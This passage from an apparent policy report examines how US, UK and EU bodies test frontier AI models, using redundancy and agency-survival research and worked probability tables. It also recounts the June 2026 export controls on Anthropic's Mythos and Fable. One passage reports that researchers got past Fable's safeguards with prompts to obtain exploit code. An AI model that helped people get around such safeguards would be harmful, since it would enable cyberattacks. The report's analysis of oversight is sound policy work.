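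Supporters of the AI Act can fairly call this a loss of protection. One private instruction was apparently enough to halt the US center's publications, whereas this change took about eight months. The European Commission had to propose it publicly, in November 2025, and then get approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and the public could see who supported it.

### How long agencies last

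David Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62 per cent of US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. He also found that a change in political control was one of the main causes.

Age offers an agency little protection at first. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models how politicians learn whether an agency is failing. Serious failures are rare, so politicians need time to collect evidence, and few will close an agency straight away. The risk of termination should therefore rise, peak and then fall. In the paper's data on the same postwar agencies, the peak came about five years after the founding statute. The five-year limit in H.R. 9363 would force Congress to decide on the center's future at about the age when that risk is highest.

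In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied programmes instead of agencies, using spending data on every domestic federal programme established between 1971 and 2003. A programme's lifespan and funding depended strongly on how the current Congress's partisan make-up compared with that of the Congress that created it. Programmes did worse when their original coalition had lost seats. The unanimous committee vote for H.R. 9363 may therefore protect the center more than some of the bill's clauses do, because support from both parties is less likely to disappear in one election.

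An agency's design also seems to affect how long it survives. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), Lewis found that agencies with more insulation from the president lasted longer. Part of this may be selection, since Congress is more likely to insulate an agency that already has strong support, and that support could explain its survival. *Slaughter* has also removed one of the main kinds of insulation these agencies had.

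None of this research measures the kind of harm the center suffered in 2026. An agency that loses a third of its staff or stops publishing still counts as surviving. The studies are good evidence that abolition is a real danger and that partisan change increases it, but they can't show whether a statute would keep a testing office useful.

### Should a new government be able to change course?

Protecting an agency from politicians also protects it from voters. The Supreme Court argued in *Slaughter* that officials stay accountable to the public only through a president who can dismiss them, and that an "independent" agency often just becomes more obedient to Congress. Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to cancel Biden's AI order, so people who voted for lighter AI policy had a fair claim to see the center's priorities change, just as supporters of a president who favored stricter policy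 would.

The three dissenting justices replied that independent agencies had been part of American government since 1887. According to the Congressional Research Service, both the dissenters and Justice Gorsuch, in his concurrence, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies so much power if it had expected presidents to control them. Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to change more between administrations. That would be a particular problem for testing, because changing methods every four years would make it hard to compare one generation of models with the next.

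A statute can also make a mistake hard to correct. The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same threshold and, according to the LessWrong post, let the new under secretary raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. Nobody knows enough about AI in 2030 to write a detailed mandate for it now, which is a good reason to include expiry dates and leave technical definitions to officials.

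But these objections apply much more strongly to policy than to facts. An elected government should be able to decide whether to restrict a model, which risks to study first and who runs the testing office. It has a weaker claim to hide or alter a measurement, because voters need the measurement to judge the policy. The US already makes roughly this distinction with economic statistics. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report and well before her four-year term was due to end, but the bureau kept publishing its figures.

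Congress could write something similar for AI without testing the limits of *Slaughter*, because the president would keep control of the center's leadership and priorities. The center would have to send every completed evaluation to the senior members of both parties on its oversight committees within a fixed time, with secret material in a classified annex. It would also have to publish everything outside the annex or explain in writing why it had not. The confidentiality clauses in the current bills would need an exception for this, and some developers might test less with the center as a result. That is probably the strongest practical objection to a duty to disclose findings, but it would be much weaker if testing became mandatory.

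## When several bodies are safer than one

Congress could protect the US center with a stronger statute, or it could reduce the harm from losing it by giving a second body the same work. Reformers usually regard such duplication as waste. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, writes that the dominant scholarly view is that policymakers should remove as much of it as they can. Duplication is common in the US government, where a 2011 audit counted 82 federal programmes to ensure teacher quality and more than a dozen agencies with some responsibility for food safety.

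The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an airliner whose rudder malfunctioned in flight. The pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant. He thought public administration should learn from this.

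Landau also argued that duplication helps an organisation notice its mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that nobody could detect an error in a structure with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". For example, the US center and the UK institute had both tested the newest AI models, so in July 2026 Transformer could compare the two and ask how much the US center was finding.

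Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985). In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, he imagines a car with two independent braking circuits, each able to stop the car. The driver loses the brakes only if both circuits fail. The chance of that is the two chances of failure multiplied together, but only if the circuits really are independent.

### What independence is worth

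Suppose, for illustration, that three bodies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing the ability to test AI models over the next few years. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three lose it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that a single event, with a 6 per cent chance of happening, would disable all three bodies, while each body's total risk stays at 20 per cent. When the event doesn't happen, each body must then have a 14.9 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.149 = 0.20). The chance that the event doesn't happen but all three fail separately is 0.94 × 0.149³, or about 0.3 per cent. Adding the 6 per cent chance of the shared event gives roughly 6.3 per cent, nearly eight times the earlier answer.

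| Number of bodies | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with a 6% shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

With the shared shock, a fourth body hardly helps, and no number of bodies can bring the risk of losing them all below 6 per cent. Making the shock less likely helps much more. If its chance halves to 3 per cent and each body's total risk stays at 20 per cent, the chance of losing all three drops to 3.5 per cent. A funder who can afford only one improvement should usually separate the existing bodies rather than found another.

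### Shared shocks in AI oversight

A decision by the president is the most obvious thing that could disrupt all the American testers at once. The Commerce Department, the NSA and CISA are all part of the executive branch, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. A second testing office in the Energy Department would help if the US center lost its staff or its budget line, but not if the White House told both offices to stop publishing, because both would have to obey.

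An office that belonged to Congress would be harder for a president to silence than one in the executive branch. Congress could still cut off its funding, as it did to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but the two offices would at least face different political threats. This protection would be weakest when one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

Private lawsuits are another partial backup, since plaintiffs don't take orders from the president. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a law review article, argues that well-designed overlap between public and private enforcement can make up for an agency's errors and lack of resources. But private plaintiffs usually can't examine a model before its release, so lawsuits could replace some of an agency's enforcement but very little of its testing.

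A shared funder creates the same problem outside government. Two evaluators may have separate staff and methods, but if one foundation pays for both, a change in its priorities could close both.

Institutes that test unreleased models by agreement all depend on developers' consent, so a developer's refusal to give access would stop them all. Adding a third or a tenth institute on the same terms would not protect against this. A legal right of access would remove the dependence, at least in the country that passed the law.

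Testing bodies also hire from one small pool of experts. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) described the supply of machine-learning expertise as highly concentrated. If AI companies raised pay sharply, several testing offices could lose their best people in the same year. Testers who trained at the same few companies may also overlook the same problems.

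### Testers with the same blind spots

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority result. They expected every version to contain errors, but thought two versions were unlikely to fail in the same way at the same moment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers, who each wrote a version from the same requirements. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts on his blog that each version went through a million automated tests, and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that errors were independent, but only for the problem they had set.

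AI testers could easily share errors too. If many of them rely on the UK institute's Inspect software and it has a flaw that hides a dangerous ability, they could all miss that ability.

Deliberate differences between testers can help more than independence does. Bev Littlewood showed this mathematically for engineered systems in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. In another invented example, two testers each miss 30 per cent of dangers, and half of all dangers are cyber and half biological.

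- If both are good at cyber (10 per cent missed) and poor at biology (50 per cent missed), both miss the same danger 13 per cent of the time.
- If their misses are unrelated, the figure is 9 per cent.
- If one is good at cyber and the other at biology, it falls to 5 per cent.

The two testers in the last case have different specialities, but they can back each other up because both examine both kinds of danger. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, sort military redundancy along similar lines. They ask whether the units are identical or different, and whether commanders need only the best result or use everything the units produce. Their example of different units with one job is the American nuclear forces, whose bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each have devastated the Soviet Union alone. Extra armoured divisions in the Second World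 War, by contrast, gave the army more of the same capability.

By this standard, American AI testing had less redundancy in 2026 than the number of agencies suggests. The June order added the NSA as a judge of cyber capabilities but provided no second tester for biological or chemical dangers. If the center lost the few people who work on those dangers, nothing in the order would replace them.

### How many testers it takes to stop a release

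Safety officials can mistakenly approve something dangerous or stop something safe. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both mistakes and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or keep a safe one on the ground, and an extra safety check that makes one mistake rarer can make the other more common.

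The effect depends on how officials combine the checks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three testers each miss a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 2.7% | 14.3% |
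| Two of three must agree to block | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to block | 65.7% | 0.01% |

In this example, three testers work independently, and each misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If any tester can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), but a safe model is wrongly blocked 14.3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). If all three must agree to block a release, false alarms almost disappear, but a dangerous model gets through whenever even one tester misses it. That happens 65.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), more than twice the rate for a single tester.

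The majority rule beats a single tester on both counts, but it is still a weak safeguard against a catastrophe because it lets through more than a fifth of the dangerous models. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous. Letting any one tester block a release would catch about one more of those 5 than the majority rule does, but it would also stop about 13 more safe models. Letting any tester block is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is at least 14 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but much harder if the model only writes slightly better phishing emails.

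Frequent false alarms also erode political support. About three-quarters of the models stopped under the any-tester rule would be safe, and Trump said in May 2026 that he did not want a "blocker". A government could soften the rule by letting any tester trigger a short delay and a closer look, and requiring a majority for anything longer.

For now, the US center and the UK institute can only give warnings. That makes it easier to justify having more testers, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken ban, and other testers can dispute the warning. But warnings achieve little if ministers or officials can pick the tester whose answer they prefer.

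### When extra overseers do less

The arithmetic so far treats testers like brake circuits, which work the same whether or not there is a spare, but people might make less effort when others are doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agencies that have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. He found that a political leader gains from having several agencies when their preferences differ from the leader's. If even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, the others add less, and several agencies can do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the rest.

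Ting also found that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from a disappointing agency. That finding is less reassuring for AI testing. His model is about how a leader can get good service from an agency, but in 2026 the leaders themselves stopped the US center from publishing, so their power to take work away from it was part of the danger.

Sean Gailmard found in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that when several legislative bodies can audit the same project and each learns from the others' audits, they may together carry out fewer audits than would serve them all. Similarly, a government that can read the UK institute's published findings on AI for free has less reason to pay for its own.

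Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave the gloomiest version of the argument. He was writing about guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to add more of them. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out the three dangers that Sagan saw:

- **Common-mode error.** A spare component can bring down the whole system. A second aircraft engine makes a total loss of power less likely but a fire more likely. Among guards, the equivalent is a terrorist who gets hired.
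- **Social shirking.** Each guard relies on the others to act.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks.

Each of these has an equivalent in AI testing. Every new tester that holds an unreleased model, or instructions for making a weapon, is another place they could leak from. If each tester had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak, three would have a 5.9 per cent chance of at least one. A single leak might persuade developers to stop sharing with any of them. A company might also release a model sooner because three institutes had looked at it, even if none had looked closely.

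Ghaffarzadegan examined Sagan's argument with a computer simulation of a guard force. Infiltrators made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made their effect worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the force more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but not how often the problem occurs, because Ghaffarzadegan had little real data to use.

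Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much shirking is assumed to result. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, and six are useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a twentieth of its current level, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective as guards are added, and stays that way. Bunn added that a larger force can solve some of the problems its size creates, since it has enough guards for a rule that nobody does a critical job alone.

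The same calculation can be done for AI testers. If any one of three testers can raise the alarm, each would have to miss more than about 67 per cent of dangers before the three together did worse than one diligent tester who missed 30 per cent (0.67³ is about 0.30). Testers will probably slacken somewhat, but that much slackening seems improbable as long as each signs its own findings. Shared blind spots are a more serious worry, because they can cancel the benefit of having several testers even when all of them work hard.

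Bunn wanted to settle the question about guards with data from mock attacks. Governments could similarly give several testers a model with known hidden flaws and record which flaws each one finds. This would show whether the testers tend to miss the same flaws. Like guards, testers would probably try harder than usual if they suspected an exercise.

### One central body or many

Cihon and colleagues examined a related choice between one international organisation for AI and a patchwork of many. They wrote in January 2020, before either government had a testing institute, and drew mainly on the history of trade and environmental agreements.

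A strong argument for a central body is that separate ones can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. This created a problem for climate negotiators, and governments had to amend the protocol to resolve the conflict. A central body can also have more influence. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

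Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues did not take a side. They thought a well-designed central body could work, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

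A system of several oversight bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. This is less reassuring if they all depend on the same few companies for access, because they could then quite easily fail together.

Some of the evidence from Cihon and colleagues applies less well to testing than to making rules. Countries have to agree on a rule before it binds them, whereas a testing institute can start work as soon as it has staff and a model to test, so slowness is a weaker objection to a shared testing institute than to a shared rule-making body. Their worry that fragmented organisations would each have to hire the same sought-after machine-learning specialists is a stronger argument for sharing, because testing needs far more of those specialists than treaty work does.

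The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for polycentric governance, in which many authorities overlap. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. The studies challenged the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them. Supporters say that separate authorities can try different policies and learn from each other's results.

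AI testing could benefit from that kind of experiment, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure many dangerous abilities. But unlike farmers on a shared canal, who can see when water is missing, outsiders can't see what an unreleased model does. Testers can learn from each other only if they share their methods and results. The US center's halt on publication therefore also deprived other testers of a chance to check their own work, unless they received the findings privately.

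### What overlap costs

Duplicate oversight burdens the companies under review. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and business in China and found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic overlap, though not linearly. For AI developers, much of the burden would be delay. The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days for government access. If three testers each took 30 days, they would need 90 days working in turn. Working at once, they would need only 30, but also more help from the company's engineers. Shared security rules and a single set of model documents would save effort without making the testers use the same methods.

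Overlap can also let a company choose the most lenient regulator. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN meetings a lower priority. Testing carries a similar danger. If a developer may release a model once any of three testers has cleared it, only a unanimous refusal can stop the release. That rule lets through 65.7 per cent of dangerous models, so letting a company shop around can make three testers much worse than one. The plan for AI companies to hire their own external auditors carries this risk, unless somebody else assigns the auditor or the company has to publish every auditor's findings.

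When several bodies are in charge, the public may not know whom to blame. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this objection to a dispute in the early 1940s, when Herman Finer argued that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. The White House's testing framework, which reportedly has no single office in charge, has this weakness. But Finer's objection applies much more to making decisions than to gathering evidence. Several testers could report separately while one named official decided whether to act against a model and had to explain any failure to act on a warning.

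A spare body is also an easy target for budget cuts. A 2010 law requires Congress's audit office to look for duplicate federal programmes every year and recommend which to merge or eliminate, and a second AI testing office would be an obvious candidate. Doran gives the example of the F-35 fighter. Congress had authorised engines from two rival manufacturers, but in February 2011 the House voted to end funding for one of them, largely because of its cost. He also argues that Congress mostly creates duplicates by accident, because its committees have overlapping territories. Congress may therefore fund spare bodies where committees compete and provide no backup for the functions that most need it.

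The most serious drawback of having several bodies is probably that they divide scarce talent. The US center had roughly 30 staff in 2026, and the UK institute put four specialists on a single attempt to extract an anthrax recipe. If Congress divided 30 people among three offices, each would have ten, enough for two such teams with two people left for everything else. If each office missed 70 per cent of dangers because it was too small, the three together would still miss 34 per cent, more than one good office that missed 30 per cent.

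A handful of people can receive a tester's results, keep them safe and publish what is fit for the public, which takes far fewer experts than testing does. The US center kept its testers in 2026 but mostly lost the ability to publish. A small second office with a right to the center's results would therefore have helped more than a second laboratory, provided that the office did not answer to the White House.

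## Other governments and US states as substitutes

Congress may not need to pay for a backup testing office if other governments already do some of the work. The UK institute tests many of the same models as the US center, the European Union has legal powers that both lack, and California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can limit what a foreign body can test.

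### What the UK institute can take over

The UK institute is the obvious candidate to take over testing from the US center. It might even be better at it, since Transformer's comparison of developers' safety documents credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none.

Anthropic's announcements make the gap look smaller. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center was clearly testing the model, even if the companies published no flaws under its name. OpenAI had already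 credited the center in September 2025 with discovering two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

Anthropic had a good reason to quote the center's praise, because it was trying to reassure customers after the government forced it to withdraw the model. The center was not publishing most of its assessments at the time, so the public learned the center's opinion of Fable's safeguards from their developer, and developers are much less likely to pass on unfavourable opinions.

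The UK institute can fill that gap when it has access. The think tank CEPA reports that in April 2026 the institute published its evaluation of the first version of Mythos within a week. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. American hospitals and banks could use that finding as easily as British ones.

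Other parts of the center's work are harder for the UK institute to take over. It can draw on British intelligence and weapons experts, but it can't arrange tests that use American secrets without American permission. It can send its findings to Washington, but US officials have even less reason to consult a foreign office than their own. It also has no right to access the models, and Rost points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before a release.

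### The international network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member.

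The network mostly helps its members compare methods. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to see whether their results matched. Small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score, so these comparisons help in developing standards. But the network has no laboratory of its own and no right to see unreleased models.

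Rost writes that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is now increasingly nominal. He gives no date for a withdrawal. The published list of participants in the network's third exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, includes the European Commission and eight countries but not the United States. This is good evidence that the US had stopped taking part in at least some joint tests, but it doesn't show that the US had formally left the programme.

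The US also kept its separate arrangements with Britain. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum that committed their institutes to share research and run at least one joint test. Transformer reported in July 2026 that a memorandum on research and testing still existed, at least technically. The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 promised a partnership between the two institutes, including staff exchanges, although Washington reportedly paused talks under the deal three months later. None of these documents is legally binding. Either government could stop cooperating without announcing a withdrawal, so the memorandum's continued existence is weak evidence of how much the two institutes still share.

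British leadership may help the network survive a loss of American interest, but it makes the network depend more on one institute. It could also make Washington suspicious. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, argues that the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. According to TNW's account of the argument, a British-led network that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

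### The June 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The clearest test of a foreign substitute came in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

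| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable: the public. Mythos: selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access | Nobody, because Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos | Mythos: selected US organisations |
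| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable | Fable: the public worldwide. Mythos: US organisations, with talks about foreign partners continuing |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency starts testing Mythos 5 | Mythos: at least one EU body |

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June. It was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

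The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could check this claim because most of the models it named were publicly available.

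### Who made the decision

The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, the former AI czar; Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; several business leaders; and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Chris Fall, the US center's director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the center had only a peripheral role.

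Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the negotiations, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction. Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

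The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown identifies several problems with this. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A regulation about particular countries was also an odd basis for a rule that covered all foreigners.

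One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the department lifted the controls after 18 days, the courts may never rule on whether they were lawful. A future commerce secretary could therefore try to impose them again.

The administration also had a serious reason to worry about Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the model. But this is a much stronger argument for keeping the model from hostile governments than for keeping it from allied testers who were helping to find flaws in its safeguards.

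### What foreign testers lost

The UK institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but because of the order it lost the chance to examine the model when a new problem appeared. While the models were unavailable, the US center tested Anthropic's replacement safeguards. The company's announcement mentions no British test of them.

The first exemption did not help foreign governments either. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all the trusted companies and agencies that could use Mythos after 26 June were American. The UK institute must have regained access to Mythos 5 by September, because it had written about the model's behaviour by then, but the exact date is not public.

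The European Union waited longer. Anthropic had offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took that access away a few days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have.

The US government could limit access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that in late June OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A company or its customers have very little to challenge in court when the government makes an informal request instead of issuing a formal order.

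The September dispute over the UK institute was similar. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release but reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes a further refusal as Anthropic's second within a month. The institute had regained early access by October, but it might now have to wait until US testers have finished. If US testing takes up most of the time before a release, the British tests may finish too late to change anything.

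Observers drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 case. McBride said that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than the next two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US center. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted governments to make testing mandatory. His proposal would help with a reluctant company, but it would not solve the June problem, because a British law requiring Anthropic to provide a model would force the company to break either British or American law.

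Foreign bodies are a better backup against neglect of the US center than against deliberate interference by the US government. If the center lost its funding or its best staff, the UK institute could take over much of its testing, provided that developers agreed. The main limit on foreign substitutes is that if the White House wanted less outside testing, it could probably restrict the UK institute too.

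### The British debate about dependence

On 7 July, a week after the US lifted the controls, a committee of British MPs cited them as evidence that the UK relies too heavily on its allies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) is mainly about how Britain uses research in its foreign policy, and its main examples are health, quantum technology and space.

British ministers had argued that the UK could have "sovereign" capability in a technology without owning every part of it. It could rely partly on leverage, by having enough to offer its allies that they would keep sharing. The committee said the restrictions on Anthropic's models exposed shortcomings in this approach. It warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026).

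The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said more bluntly when she presented the report to the Commons two days later that the American ban proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

The committee asked the government to define technological sovereignty, identify the country's main dependencies, and explain how it would balance domestic capability against partnerships. Ministers had refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities they wanted. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee's reply that this secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but was leaving British companies "in the dark".

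More British technology would help British users, but it would help the UK institute much less, because the institute needs to test the models people use, and most of the strongest are American. Its testers could practise on a British model, and ministers could perhaps use it to bargain for access, but testing it would not show what the next version of Mythos could do.

A University of Surrey paper makes the more relevant suggestion that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee could state that export controls would not apply to named testers at the UK institute, or that the US would give notice before cutting them off. A president could still break it, but would have to do so openly and with some damage to diplomatic relations. The existing memorandum evidently did not prevent the June order from covering British testers.

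The UK institute also has some leverage, because it finds flaws that developers want to fix and the US government benefits from the results. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence that the US would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI. This leverage may explain why the restrictions were brief, although public accounts of the negotiations focus on American companies and officials and describe little British role in ending them.

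### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, doesn't have to rely on developers' goodwill. The EU AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

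The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Office can first demand documents and other information, and a company that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine. If this isn't enough to determine whether the company is complying, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The company may have to provide access to the model through its normal software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the company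 to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. This is a serious threat, and it doesn't require the agreement of the US federal government.

But the Office can't replace the US center's testing before release. The Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a developer puts a model on the European market. A company can develop a model, use it internally for months and give it to American partners without making it available in Europe. The UK institute's voluntary system can cover some of these unreleased models, so it may be more useful than the EU's law for early warning.

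American export controls could also weaken the Office. If the US barred a new model from leaving the country, the developer couldn't sell it in Europe, and the Office would have little to enforce under the Act. If the model was already on sale in Europe, as Fable was in June, the Office could still demand documents about it. But testing it would involve foreign access, which the American order prohibited without a licence. The EU's large market gives it more bargaining power than Britain has, but even with its legal powers it would still depend on American permission.

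Staffing is another constraint. Only some of the Office's employees supervise the most advanced models, because it also handles research, industrial policy and the wider AI Act. The Commission has put the Office's total workforce at more than 125, compared with roughly 100 at the UK institute. The Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, but they would come from the same small pool of testers that everyone else uses.

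Rost reports that only three of the EU's 27 members had named both of their required national authorities by early 2025. The delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises those itself. For the same reason, the national authorities provide little backup, since they could not simply take over the AI Office's powers if the Office were weak. Rost also writes that American lobbying for lighter regulation has influenced how the EU puts the Act into effect, so the Office isn't completely insulated from US politics.

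### California and New York

The president can't dismiss US state officials or order them to stop publishing. Many of the leading developers are based in California, so the state doesn't need anyone's permission to regulate them.

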